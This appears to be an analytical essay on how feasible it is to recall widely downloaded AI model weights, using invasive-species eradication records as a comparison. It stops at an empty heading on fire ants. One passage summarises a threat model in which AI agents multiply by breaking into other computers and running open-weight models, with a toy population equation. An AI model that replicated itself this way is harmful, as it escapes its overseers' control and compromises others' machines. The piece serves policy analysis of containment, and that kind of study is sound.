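# How feasible it is to recall AI models after wide release, judged against invasive species eradication

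## What eradicating a species and recalling a model mean

Recalling an AI model means ending its use everywhere, including on computers its developer does not own. A developer or a government may want to do this when a model turns out, after release, to have a dangerous ability or a serious flaw. The standard view is that nobody can recall a model that has been available for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to shape, states that once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The argument is based on how files spread, and the passage cites no attempt at recall.

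Biologists have worked on a similar problem for more than a century. They have tried to remove every goat, rat or muskrat from a given place, sometimes successfully, and have recorded what it took. From these campaigns they have learned which conditions must be met to remove every animal. Each condition has a rough counterpart for AI models, though the outcome of an eradication can't predict whether a model can be recalled.

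### Weights, copies and withdrawal

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model and determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored in ordinary files, so anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and a single surviving copy preserves the whole trained model.

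Developers differ in how widely they share that file. Users reach a hosted model over the internet, while its weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents. Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 are examples. GPT-5's customers can also fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own data, without holding the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. This omission hardly matters for recall, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and to change it.

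The developer of a hosted model can change or stop the service for every user at once, as happened when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026. The developer keeps that power only as long as no outsider obtains the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they expect stolen weights to pose much the same risks as published ones.

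Downloaders can also alter a model's weights, compress them or train them further, and the resulting model is called a derivative. Hugging Face, the best-known hosting platform (a site from which people download weights), held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, including derivatives, according to Özcan and colleagues. Anyone who orders a recall has to decide whether it covers derivatives. If the reason for the recall is a dangerous ability, leaving out derivatives that keep the ability defeats the purpose. Biologists can mostly agree on which animals are goats, but it is much less clear how much retraining turns one model into another.

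Withdrawal is more limited than recall. The developer takes down the file or the hosting platform deletes the page, which stops further supply but leaves existing copies where they are. Bengio and colleagues grant that removing a model from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face puts a significant barrier in front of casual misusers, though a motivated person can still use a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Their denial applies only to recall. Licence terms do little to control the copies that remain. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used the company's models anyway, which Özcan and colleagues cite as evidence that such terms are weakly binding.

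### Eradication, containment and suppression

The definition of eradication that most biologists cite comes from Bomford and O'Brien's *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (2020), the core of which they first published in 1995. They define eradication as the "complete and permanent removal of all wild populations" from a specified area, in a campaign with a time limit. They regard a campaign with no end date as continuing control.

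The definition is deliberately strict. "Complete" means that removing almost all of a population is not enough. John Parkes, a New Zealand pest ecologist whom they quote, warned managers trying to eradicate a pest that an operation which "kills 99% of the population is a failure". "Permanent" excludes eradications that do not last. California once counted 27 successful eradications of insect pests, but 15 of them were of the same species, the oriental fruit fly. The word "wild" makes the definition more lenient, because animals in zoos and on farms do not count against a campaign unless they escape. By the same logic, a developer could recall a model and still keep a copy in secure storage for research.

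Most pest management aims for less than eradication. Robertson, Mill and colleagues (2020), in *A proposed unified framework to describe the management of biological invasions*, sorted the field's overlapping terms by what happens to the species. Containment limits the spread of a population that goes on breeding. Suppression reduces its numbers or range, and managers normally have to repeat the work indefinitely. Complete reproductive removal falls between suppression and eradication. No breeding population remains, but staff have to keep clearing new arrivals or sprouting seeds. A platform that deletes a model and each new upload of it is doing something close to this on its own site, but across the internet the same work amounts to suppression. The framework requires managers to name the area because clearing a species from an enclosed pond eradicates it there but only suppresses it in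 the country.

Icelandic law has one word for eradication and another for every other kind of intervention. Under the second term, the state has subsidised hunters to shoot American mink since 1958, at an estimated cost of more than $21 million. Robertson and colleagues doubt that anyone could eradicate mink from Iceland, but they think the money might have been better spent if the law had used more exact terms. A company that announced a "recall" after taking down a download page would invite the same confusion between full removal and lesser measures.

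### Bomford and O'Brien's six conditions

Bomford and O'Brien drew their conditions for eradication from goat hunts on New Zealand's offshore islands, the removal of coypus (large South American rodents) in England, and attempts to eradicate human diseases. They consider three of the conditions essential.

Eradicating a species requires a rate of removal that exceeds the rate of increase at every population density; otherwise the decline stops. This is very hard to do. When hunters thin out a population, the survivors have more food, breed faster and live longer. Feral pigs under culling have increased by an estimated 86% a year. Each further animal also takes longer to find.

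To eradicate a species from an area, immigration has to be zero. This is easy on remote islands, and fences or baited margins can sometimes achieve it on a mainland, at a continuing cost. People can also be a source of new animals. Recreational hunters in Australia are believed to have released goats to hunt, and Bomford and O'Brien think it is probably impossible to eradicate feral cats wherever residents keep cats as pets.

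Eradication requires every animal that can breed to be at risk from at least one method. If some animals avoid traps and pass the habit on, trapping alone will leave a trap-shy population. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, managers removed the last possums by combining traps, poison and trained dogs.

The other three conditions are desirable, and they decide whether eradication is a better choice than continuing control. Managers should be able to detect animals at low density, or they cannot tell whether eradication is progressing or complete. An index can replace a full count if it still responds when numbers are close to zero. The benefits should outweigh those of control after discounting, which gives future gains less weight than present ones. In a hypothetical case with favourable figures, ten years of spending on eradication may pay for itself within 30 years at a discount rate of zero,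 but does not at 10%. Finally, the social and political setting has to be suitable, which includes public support and laws that let staff onto private land.

If any essential condition is not met, the attempt will fail. If a desirable one is not met, eradication is much less feasible and much less attractive, and Bomford and O'Brien advise against starting unless all six hold. They applied the test to three cases. Feral goats across mainland Australia failed on immigration, because farm goats escape. Rabbits passed on immigration but failed on cost. Foxes in Yathong Nature Reserve, in New South Wales, did best. Staff believed that they had removed every resident fox from 20,400 hectares, for $18,000 excluding research. They were then spending about $16,000 a year on baiting in and around the reserve to keep young foxes from moving in, and some still got through. In the terms of Robertson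 and colleagues, this looks like complete reproductive removal, maintained at a yearly cost.

Biologists have not quite agreed on whether detection is an essential condition for eradication or only a desirable one. A year after the 1995 paper, Braysher, O'Brien and Bomford (1996) moved it to the essential list in *Towards "Best Practice" Vertebrate Pest Management in Australia*. Byrom and Parkes's later version, in *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*, adds a rule against net harm to valued species and the environment and returns detection to the desirable conditions. Either view is defensible for animals, because an aircraft can spread poison bait over an island and kill rats that nobody ever sees. Ordinary downloaded weights can't be eliminated this way. Somebody has to locate the copy, or the machine that runs it, before doing anything about it, so detection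 is an essential condition for recalling models.

### The conditions as premises about models

For models, the six conditions come down to three premises. People and platforms must remove copies faster than others replace them. Searchers must be able to find every copy and act on it. Someone must have the authority, money and public consent to continue the recall until it is complete.

Replacement includes new downloads, repeat uploads under other names, and new derivatives. It also includes re-releases by people who want the model in circulation, the equivalent of the hunters who let goats go. The equivalent of a trap-shy animal is a copy that no available method reaches, such as one on a computer without an internet connection or in a country whose government will not cooperate.

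Immigration needs more care, because eradication always refers to a defined area, while recall in the strict sense refers to the whole world. After a worldwide recall, a model could not return from outside the area, so it could reappear only from a copy the searchers missed, from the developer's own store, or from someone training an equivalent model afresh. The requirements of zero immigration and of putting every individual at risk are then almost the same. They differ when the aim is smaller, such as clearing a model from one company, platform or country. A smaller aim is easier to achieve but harder to maintain, much as at Yathong.

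### How a file differs from an animal

Goats left alone on an island multiply, but a model file remains one file until a person or a program copies it. Growth depends on demand, which may fade when a better model appears. Copying by a program is a real possibility. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists several ways in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) might multiply, and one is to break into other people's computers, then download and run open-weight models there.

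A stored model also stays usable as long as the drive works or someone moves the data to a new one in time. By contrast, the last few animals of a population may fail to find mates and die out without further eradication work, as Bomford and O'Brien note, although in some cases a single fertile pair can bring the population back. Weeds are a closer match to stored models because their seeds can lie dormant in the soil, so managers must keep returning to ground that looks clear.

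The third difference is that a file does nothing unless someone runs it, which favours recall. Strictly speaking, a recall succeeds if nobody uses the remaining copies. Running a model takes hardware, and hardware can be easier to find than a file. How much this helps depends on the model. According to Özcan and colleagues, some of the ten text-generation models downloaded most from Hugging Face in mid-2025 were about 400 times the size of others. The difficulty of getting the hardware therefore ranges from trivial to serious.

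Crawley and Tanaka's model reflects this difference by counting only active systems. Copying weights adds nothing to the population until it produces another running system that can help to add more. A population of N cooperating agents changes at a rate proportional to N[κp(N) − μ]. Here p(N) is the probability that a joint attempt to gain more computing resources succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds per existing agent, and μ is the fraction of agents lost, for example to shutdowns, in the time one attempt takes. The population shrinks whenever p(N) is smaller than μ/κ. Since larger groups succeed more often, there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. In one worked example, the critical size is about 463 agents. This is a toy model, and it does not establish that any present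 population is near such a threshold.

If the idea of a critical size roughly holds for running agents, defenders would not have to catch every one. They could push the number below that size and keep up the rate of shutdowns while the rest died out. This does not apply to stored files, which are not lost at a comparable rate. A campaign that stopped every running copy but left a few files on private disks would end use of the model for the time being, but anyone with a file could start it again.

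### Earlier comparisons between AI and ecology

Other writers have used ecology for different purposes. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems. The nearest precedent for a comparison with invasive species is *Python Hunting*, a law article that Stone and Stone completed in September 2025. It compares the Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades with abandoned machines that run on AI, such as driverless taxis, delivery robots and military equipment. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first snakes, and nobody can now identify those people and sue them. An abandoned robot might likewise keep working when its owner cannot be traced or cannot pay.

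They draw on the rules for invasive species to design regulation for AI. They propose licences for its inventors, producers and importers, tags for individual machines, kill switches, and bounties on strays. They also concede that Florida seems to be failing to control its pythons. Whether anyone can recall a model's weights is a separate question, and a harder one in at least one respect. A stray robot is in one place at a time, so capturing it removes it for good, but the same weights can be on thousands of disks at once.

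## How often eradication succeeds and what predicts it

Campaigns to eradicate rats or goats from an island usually succeed, but most campaigns to eradicate a weed from a district fail. Recorded success rates range from 88% down to about 4%. Judging a model recall by this record requires deciding which campaigns it resembles, and that depends on why the rates differ so much.

### Vertebrates on islands

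The highest success rate comes from islands. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool*, analysed 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019, nearly all of them against mammals. They counted each species on each island as a separate attempt and left out campaigns that covered only part of an island. In 1,081 attempts, managers removed the species and it had not returned. In another 167, they removed it but it later came back, and 146 attempts failed. The remaining 156 had no result to count because they were still running, awaiting confirmation, only planned or abandoned partway.

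The published success rate of 88% is based on 1,081 successes and 146 failures, and excludes reinvasions. Excluding them can be justified, because rats reaching an island again years after the last one died doesn't show that the original operation was done badly. But a reinvaded island doesn't meet Bomford and O'Brien's definition of eradication, which requires permanent removal. If reinvasions count as failures, the rate falls to 78%. This figure is better for thinking about recall, because a recalled model is meant to stay out of use.

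The size of this correction varies a great deal by species:

| Target | Removed | Removed, then reinvaded | Failed | Success rate without reinvasions | Success rate with reinvasions as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 135 | 74 | 88% | 72% |
| Goats and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 150 | 4 | 13 | 92% | 90% |
| Cats | 80 | 5 | 12 | 87% | 82% |
| Rabbits and hares | 74 | 1 | 7 | 91% | 90% |
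| Dogs and foxes | 59 | 2 | 7 | 89% | 87% |
| Mice | 51 | 7 | 19 | 73% | 66% |
| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 49 | 7 | 2 | 96% | 84% |
| Pigs | 24 | 1 | 2 | 92% | 89% |
| All vertebrates, including groups not listed | 1,081 | 167 | 146 | 88% | 78% |

Rats account for four-fifths of all reinvasions. Stoats and their relatives have the highest eradication success rate of any group, but they fall below goats, pigs and rabbits when reinvasions count as failures.

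People make eradication somewhat harder. The success rate was 82% on the 135 inhabited islands, again excluding reinvasions, which implies just under 90% on the uninhabited ones. But these data count an island with a handful of residents as inhabited, so the 82% is weak evidence about places where many people live.

Half of the successful rat eradications were also on islands of about ten hectares or less, although a few large islands raise the average to about 170 hectares. The success rate has stayed close to 88% even though managers have since moved to larger islands. This is probably partly because methods have improved, especially with the dropping of poison bait from aircraft. How managers choose their islands may also contribute.

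### Plant pests and diseases

The record is much worse for the pests and plant diseases that agricultural authorities deal with. *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) covers 136 campaigns from 26 countries against invertebrates, weeds, and the fungi, bacteria and viruses that attack plants. Authorities had declared success in 66 of them, or 49%.

Pluess and colleagues wanted to test four factors that earlier writers had thought important: how soon the campaign began, how far the species had spread, how well prepared the authorities were, and whether the site was an island. They recorded spread on a four-level scale. A local infestation was confined to a single isolated site, such as a glasshouse or a group of trees. A regional infestation had up to ten separate sites, and a national one usually had more than ten. An international campaign involved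 several countries, or several states or provinces in the United States and Canada.

They then fitted a statistical model for every combination of the four factors and compared how well each explained the outcomes, with a penalty for complexity. The best model used only infestation size. An increase of one standard deviation in size, about one level on the scale in these data, cut the odds of success by roughly 43%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13% to 62%, but infestation size was the only factor whose interval excluded zero. Of the 44 national campaigns, 32% succeeded.

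Pluess and colleagues found that being on an island made no detectable difference to whether eradication succeeded, but they counted the whole of New Zealand as an island. An insect that has spread across New Zealand can be on thousands of people's land, while the typical rat campaign took place on an island that staff could treat from shore to shore. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the record on rats and goats.

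The results for speed and preparedness should be read with some caution. Authorities began within a year in 74% of the campaigns, which left few slow ones for comparison. A campaign counted as prepared if a document such as a contingency plan existed, and Pluess and colleagues suspect that carrying out a plan matters more than having one. An early start may also help because it catches the infestation while it is small, and in an analysis that includes size, that benefit would appear as an effect of size.

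Later that year the same group found more evidence for starting early. In *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns against Alien Species?*, Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012) enlarged the collection to 173 campaigns, of which 88 (50.9%) succeeded. This time they used classification trees to test 29 possible predictors. A classification tree splits the campaigns in two by the yes-or-no question that best separates successes from failures, then splits each group again in the same way.

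A decision tree that put the factors managers can influence first split campaigns by size at an infested area of 4,905 hectares. Below that size, 66.7% of campaigns succeeded, and above it 32.5%. Among the larger infestations, campaigns that began within 11 months of detection succeeded 46.6% of the time, compared with 15.2% for those that began later. In a related method, which combines the predictions of many small trees, success became unlikely if authorities waited more than about four years, and was slightly less likely on islands than on mainlands.

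The two studies differ on speed partly because they tested for different patterns. The first tested whether the odds of success changed steadily with each month of delay. The second could detect a threshold and found one at about four years, but the starting date no longer mattered for invasions more than 50 years old. A steady trend fits that pattern poorly. The data also differed, because Pluess and colleagues could add 37 campaigns to the second study by using trees that handle missing values, while the first method required complete records.

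A tree-building method that searches 29 predictors for the best cut-off points will find some that reflect only chance patterns in the sample. When Pluess and colleagues tested the tree on campaigns they had held back while building it, it classified about two-thirds of them correctly, compared with half for guessing. It is safer to treat the threshold as a few thousand hectares than as 4,905. The second study also does not independently confirm the first, since the two share most of their campaigns.

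Neither study could test money, staffing or public support. For the first study, cost figures existed for only 35% of campaigns and staffing figures for 15%. For the second study, Pluess and colleagues asked contributors how well the parties involved had coordinated their work. Of 148 replies, 120 were "well functioning" and only one reported no coordination, so the answers varied too little to compare. Infestation size is therefore the best predictor among the factors that people recorded, which may leave out some of the most important ones.

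### Weeds

The practical limit for weeds is much lower than a few thousand hectares. In 2002, Rejmánek and Pitcairn reported on 53 infestations of 18 species in California over 28 years. Eradication was usually possible for infestations smaller than one hectare, and it succeeded in about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares. The researchers thought it very unlikely to succeed above 1,000 hectares with the resources agencies normally commit.

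Results were even worse in the Galápagos, where a review of 30 projects found that only four had succeeded, according to Pluess and colleagues. The projects targeted 23 plant species with limited distributions on four islands, so they had the advantages of isolation and infestations that were fairly small at the start.

The New Zealand evidence is more informative because it covers every attempt by one agency, including the unsuccessful ones. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* (Howell 2012) reports on all 111 programmes that the country's Department of Conservation started between 1998 and 2004. By 2008, staff had cleared every known infestation in four programmes and abandoned 21. The other 86 were still running, and staff had not cleared a single infestation in half of them. The department had expected to finish 47 programmes by then, but had cleared all the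 sites in only one of them.

The success rate of 4 out of 111 is provisional, because weed eradications commonly take ten years or more and some of the 86 programmes then still under way may have succeeded since. Of the 25 programmes that had either cleared their weeds or stopped trying, 4 (16%) had succeeded.

All four successes began with fewer than ten infestations and a total area below one hectare. Yet many programmes of similar size made little progress, and across the programmes still running, initial area had no relation to progress. Size may still matter, because Howell's data suggest that staff often didn't know the real size when they began. In 15 of the 21 abandoned programmes, they had failed to map the weed's full extent. Staff on one programme, against butterfly bush, found 131 new infestations in four years. Programmes where staff found new infestations faster made less progress.

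The strongest predictor was which of the department's local areas ran the programme. Howell speculates that some areas chose more achievable projects and searched more thoroughly. In 35 of the 90 programmes they had not abandoned, staff visited fewer than three-quarters of the known infestations in an average year. Some told Howell that they saw no value in spending a whole day looking for a weed and not finding it.

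### Ants and other arthropods

Ant eradication campaigns succeed more often than weed programmes and less often than rat campaigns. Hoffmann, Luque and colleagues (2016), in *Improving invasive ant eradication as a conservation tool*, found 316 ant campaigns, of which 144 succeeded, 74 failed and 98 had no known outcome, mostly because they were still in progress. The success rate among campaigns with a known result was 66%.

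In Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis of ant eradications, neither the size of the treated area nor whether it was on an island or a continent had a statistically significant effect on success. But 122 of the 137 successes with a recorded area covered less than ten hectares, which left little variation in size to analyse. A single campaign in Brisbane accounts for about 8,300 of the 9,500 hectares ever cleared of invasive ants, and ants have since moved back into part of that area. The analysis also excluded older programmes that sprayed insecticides now widely banned. One of those treated more than 56 million hectares of the southeastern United States over 16 years without eradicating its target. Including such programmes would probably have made size look more important.

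The target's biology also matters. *Sociality reduces the probability of eradication success of arthropod pests* (Howse, Haywood and Lester, 2023) analyzed 239 attempts to eradicate arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, and found that eradication is less likely to succeed against social insects. One likely reason is that poison bait attracts the workers that gather food, but the queens may not get enough of it to die.

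The largest collection of arthropod campaigns contains 672 programmes in 91 countries. The size of the infested area again helped to determine the outcome, as did how easily people could detect the species. The amount spent did not, though spending may still help. Spending depended mostly on the size of the infestation, and large infestations are harder to eradicate, so high spending often goes with a poor prospect of success.

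### Why small islands are easier

These studies suggest that an island helps because its coast limits how far the species can spread and the sea reduces the number of new arrivals. The primer *Species eradication for ecosystem restoration* describes islands as "isolated and discrete", unlike most continental and ocean systems. Managers get both benefits on a small island, but on a large one where the species is already everywhere they get only the second, and the search may be as hard as on a continent.

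The costs of successful campaigns fit this account. Removals of mammals from islands and from larger land masses in northern Europe follow roughly the same relationship between cost and area, so islands are not cheaper to clear for their size. Eradications of land plants in California follow it too. Each time the area doubles, the cost per hectare falls by about 10% but the total cost rises by about 80%, so clearing an area a thousand times larger costs roughly 350 times as much. These figures cover only successful campaigns, so they don't show how many large ones ran out of money.

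### How far the rates can be trusted

Failed eradications are less likely to be recorded than successful ones. Spatz and colleagues acknowledge this but expect their overall rates to hold up. A simple calculation mostly supports them. If only half of all failures were in their database, the true success rate would be 79% instead of 88%. For the true rate to be 50%, the database would have to be missing more than 900 failures, over six times the number it contains.

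For plant pests, the bias may even be in the opposite direction. Pluess and colleagues cite the ecologist Daniel Simberloff, who argues that successful eradications often go unnoticed while failures get a lot of publicity. It is hard to say who is right without a complete list of attempts. Howell compiled such a list for one agency, and that agency has the lowest success rate of all, which is at least a reason to be wary of collections that depend on what people chose to report.

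Studies treat unfinished campaigns differently, which distorts comparisons between them. Pluess and colleagues counted every campaign still running at the end of 2009 as a failure, while Spatz and colleagues left unfinished ones out of their success rate. A fairer comparison applies the stricter rule to every study and counts a campaign as successful only if the species was at some point declared gone. The rate for island vertebrates then falls to 81%, with planned campaigns counted as failures and reinvaded islands as successes. The rate for ants falls from 66% to 46%, while the rate for plant pests stays at 49%. Differences in counting therefore explain only a small part of the gap between island vertebrates and plant pests, but all of the apparent advantage of ants over plant pests.

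The choice of sites is a more serious problem, and recalculating the rates can't fix it. Managers usually try to eradicate a species where they think they can. Over 80% of the world's archipelagos probably have invasive rodents, but the island data cover attempts on fewer than 1,000 islands, and eight countries made 80% of those attempts. In the first study by Pluess and colleagues, 62% of the plant-pest campaigns took place in artificial habitats such as farms, gardens and glasshouses, which may be easier to clear than natural ones. The published success rates therefore describe campaigns that someone had already judged worth attempting.

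Even so, this kind of screening does not guarantee success. New Zealand's Department of Conservation ranked its possible weed programmes partly by feasibility and still got the results that Howell describes.

A government would want to recall a model because of what the model can do, whether or not it was easy to recall, so recalls would not go through the same selection. The most capable open-weight models may also be among the most popular, in which case the models that most need recalling would tend to be the hardest to recall. If so, even an accurate eradication rate would be too optimistic for them.

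### Which campaigns a recall resembles

A reference class is the group of past cases whose success rate serves as a starting point for judging a new one. The island campaigns are the wrong reference class for a model that many people have downloaded, even though they are numerous and well documented. Their 88% success rate comes from mostly uninhabited places that managers could treat completely and where the sea kept out most replacements. Poison was the main method in 95% of the successful rat eradications, and it let managers avoid the kind of search that a recall would require.

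Comparing a model recall with eradication campaigns requires a measure of infestation size for the model. *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication of an alien plant species* (Galera, Rudak and Wódkiewicz, 2022) lists 24 factors that may affect whether a plant eradication succeeds, and treats the infested area and the number of separate sites as two different factors. Area has no meaning for a model, so the comparison has to use the number of sites. The number of people and organisations that hold the weights independently of one another is a better measure of this than the number of files, because a company with copies on 500 servers can delete them all on one instruction.

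By that measure, a popular open-weight model soon passes the ten sites that separate a regional infestation from a national one, and its holders live in many countries. The obvious comparison is with international campaigns, but the first study by Pluess and colleagues included only nine. Their second study found that in artificial habitats in Europe and the Americas, local and international campaigns did better than regional and national ones. Pluess and colleagues suggest that this is because governments organise international campaigns mainly against high-priority pests, with coordination and probably extra funding from the start. The finding does not show that crossing borders makes a species easier to eradicate. As of 2019, nobody in Europe had eradicated an invasive species that had already spread to five or more EU countries.

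That leaves the 32% success rate of national campaigns as the most relevant of the broad figures. It is probably still too high an estimate for recalling most widely downloaded models, partly because the people who download them want to use them. By contrast, eradication succeeded in 91.7% of campaigns in greenhouses and other indoor sites, and Pluess and colleagues think growers are keen to get rid of a pest quickly because it costs them money.

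How much this matters depends on the reason for the recall. If the model has a flaw that harms its own users, such as a security hole in the code it writes, many of them will cooperate willingly, as growers do, and delete it. If the problem is that the model can help someone attack other people, most holders lose nothing by keeping it, and a few may have wanted it for that ability. The second kind of recall is likely to be more urgent and less successful.

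The number of holders is also uncertain from the start, as it was for New Zealand's weeds. A hosting platform can count downloads, but one person may download a model ten times, and another may share one download with a hundred colleagues. Anyone planning a recall would have to expect to keep finding new holders. Staff in New Zealand abandoned most of the programmes they gave up because they kept finding the weed in new places. For this reason, and because dormant seeds resemble stored files, the weed success rates seem a better guide than the 32%. They were 13% in the Galápagos and 16% among the New Zealand programmes that had reached an outcome, but they come from only 30 and 25 cases, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

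Recall would be more likely to succeed for some models. If only a few dozen organisations have the hardware to run a very large model, a recall that aims to end its use has only a few dozen sites to deal with. A model whose weights have just leaked to five known people is closer to a pest in a single glasshouse, until one of them posts the file publicly.

The island figures are useful for a smaller aim, such as removing a model from one company's network. The network is fairly comparable to a small island because it has a clear boundary and one management has authority over every machine inside it. Since an employee can download the model again the next day, the appropriate figure is the 72% success rate for rats, which counts reinvasions as failures.

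## Removing copies faster than they are replaced

However thorough a removal is, the population can grow again from outside, as when a rat swims to a cleared island or an employee downloads a deleted model again. A campaign also has to remove animals or copies faster than the remaining ones breed or are copied. A one-line equation combines both sources of growth and shows why removing 90% of a population every year can eradicate it in one place but never in another.

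### A model of removal and replacement

The model works in steps of one year:

next year's number = growth factor × (1 − share removed) × this year's number + arrivals

The growth factor is the number by which the population would multiply in a year if nobody interfered. Arrivals are individuals that come in from outside the area.

If trappers remove 90% of a population of 1,000 animals each year before the rest breed, and the survivors then double, the population falls to 200 after one year, 40 after two, 8 after three and fewer than 2 after four. The equation tracks averages, so it is not much use for numbers this small. The last animal may die alone, or two may be left that can breed. Another year or two of trapping will very probably remove any that remain.

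If five animals a year also arrive from neighboring land, the population falls from 1,000 to 205, 46, 14 and 8, then settles near six for as long as the trapping and the arrivals continue. This resting level equals arrivals divided by (1 − growth factor × share surviving), which here is 5 ÷ 0.8, or 6.25. Better trapping barely lowers it. Even if the trappers caught 99% a year, the population would settle at about five, because five new animals would still arrive every year, so it can reach zero only if the arrivals stop.

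Without arrivals, the share of animals that trappers must remove each year is often modest. It has to exceed 1 − 1 ÷ growth factor, which is half for a population that doubles yearly and 46% for feral pigs that increase by 86%. But the share they catch tends to fall as animals become scarce. Suppose a population doubles yearly, and trappers catch 90% a year when there are more than 50 animals but only 40% when there are fewer. The population drops from 1,000 to 200 to 40, then climbs to 48 and 58. Trappers then catch 90% again, and the population keeps falling and recovering indefinitely. Bomford and O'Brien required removal to exceed increase at every density because of this problem.

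Files can have much higher growth factors. Suppose that 1,000 copies of a model are publicly available and that hosting platforms delete 99% of them. If re-uploads turn each of the ten survivors into 200 copies before the next sweep, there will be 2,000 copies, twice as many as at the start. With a growth factor of 200, platforms have to delete more than 99.5% of copies in each sweep to reduce the total. The figure of 200 is invented, but copying a file takes so little time and effort that no physical limit rules it out.

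Platforms can lower the deletion rate they need by sweeping more often. If the 200 re-uploads are spread over a year and the platform sweeps every week, each surviving copy leads to about four new ones between sweeps, and deleting 99% each time is more than enough to reduce the total.

A weekly sweep doesn't remove private copies, which are the source of most re-uploads once the public copies are gone. If 10,000 people have the model on their own disks and one in a thousand uploads it each month, ten new public copies will appear every month, even if the platform has deleted every earlier one. If staff take three days to find and delete each copy, an average of one will be available at any time. This work may be worth doing because it makes the model harder to find, but it is suppression and has to continue for as long as the holders remain interested.

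### Why the last animals may die out and the last files do not

A population with a strong Allee effect dies out on its own once it falls below a critical size. Scarce animals may fail to find mates and lose the protection of a group. When the effect is weak, the population grows more slowly at low numbers but still grows.

In the replacement model, a strong Allee effect means that the growth factor falls below 1 when the population is small. Say the animals double yearly when there are more than 20 of them but halve when there are fewer. Trappers who have brought 1,000 down to 8 could then stop, and the remaining animals would dwindle to 4, 2 and 1. Managers sometimes create such an effect on purpose. For example, governments release sterile flies to hold a barrier against the screwworm, a livestock parasite. The rarer the wild flies are, the more likely they are to mate with a sterile one.

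The British record on escaped mammals shows that small populations can't be relied on to die out on their own. A colony of coypus near Slough did disappear in 1956 without any known control, according to Baker (2013), in *The Eradication of Coypus from Britain*. Nobody knows why, but the colony lived around a sewage works, which may have been a poor habitat. A pair of Himalayan porcupines that escaped from a Devon wildlife park in 1969 bred, and over the next ten years people found signs of porcupines across 280 square kilometres. Government trappers spent eight staff-years catching four of them. Two animals were enough to start a population, and the main effect of its small size was to make each animal more work to catch.

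Stored files aren't subject to the Allee effect, in which individuals survive or reproduce less well when their population is small. A file needs no mate and doesn't suffer from inbreeding, and one copy is as good a source as a million. A takedown may even lead people to copy each remaining file more often, if it draws attention to the model or makes users worry about losing it.

File distribution provides partial exceptions. In a BitTorrent network, where users download pieces of a file from one another, a download can stall for good once nobody with a complete copy is online. A model with few users may also lose the volunteers who keep software compatible with it. Both would slow the spread of a rare model, but anyone who still has a copy on disk can start sharing it again years later.

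### Coypus in East Anglia

Britain eradicated coypus only after correcting an early miscalculation of how fast it had to remove them. Fur farmers brought the animals to Britain from about 1929, and some escaped and spread through the wetlands of East Anglia. By the early 1960s there may have been 200,000, eating crops and burrowing into the banks of dykes.

The first campaign began in 1962. Simon Baker, later deputy head of the government's Coypu Research Laboratory, describes it in WISEArchive's oral history *A life with introduced animals*. Trappers started at the edge of the coypus' range and worked inwards in rings, hoping to drive them back into the Broads, a network of shallow lakes and reed beds. Coypus were scarce at the edge but plentiful in the Broads, where they kept breeding and moved out into the land the trappers had just cleared. The trappers also left a few behind each time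 because they had to keep advancing.

That campaign looked more successful than it was. The winter of 1962–63 was exceptionally cold, and Baker thinks it killed about 90% of the coypu population. Trappers took about 40,000 animals by 1965, but at the time people couldn't tell how much of the decline trapping had caused. Coypu numbers were low when the campaign ended, but after several mild winters the animals were a problem again.

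Before a second attempt, the laboratory tested whether trappers could clear difficult ground. Staff worked on a 30-kilometre stretch of the river Yare. They could never quite empty it because coypus came in from both ends, but they could show with reasonable certainty that any animals still there had come from outside. In the model's terms, the share removed was high enough and the remaining difficulty was arrivals. Researchers also simulated how the population would respond to 15, 30 or 45 trappers under different weather.

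The campaign that followed in 1981 had 24 trappers and three foremen. It divided East Anglia into nine regions. Each quarter, it put the most effort into the regions where trappers had recently caught the most coypus for the time they spent. This brought numbers down everywhere at a similar rate, so no dense population was left to refill the cleared land. The Slough colony was long gone, so no other wild population could supply new arrivals. A trap on a baited raft proved 50% more effective than one on land, and trappers used more and more rafts.

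Trappers who succeeded would lose their jobs, so organisers also had to keep them working hard as the catch fell. They offered a bonus of three years' pay for eradication within six years, after which it would shrink daily, reaching zero at ten years. The last viable population disappeared in April 1987, a few weeks past the six-year mark, and the trappers received almost all of the bonus. Three old males turned up later, and the one caught in December 1989 was the last wild coypu found.

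The campaign removed 34,000 coypus, although there were only about 6,000 adults in 1981. The minister responsible put the population at "over 10,000" when announcing the end of trapping (Hansard, 1989), perhaps because that figure includes young animals. On either figure, most of the coypus removed were born after the campaign started. To fall from 6,000 to one in six years, a population has to shrink by about 77% a year, even after births are counted. The trappers were helped by more cold winters than usual, so the same team might have needed longer in a mild decade.

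Someone recalling a model could repeat the mistake of 1962 by chasing obscure mirror sites while a major platform still offers the file. The lesson is to close the largest source first, which developers already do when they take down their own pages. The next step is much less clear. East Anglia's coypus were concentrated in a known place, and trappers could use their catches to decide where to go. Once the main page is gone, the remaining source of a popular model is thousands of private disks, and failing to find the model on one disk is little help in predicting whether it is on another.

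### Fire ants in the southern United States

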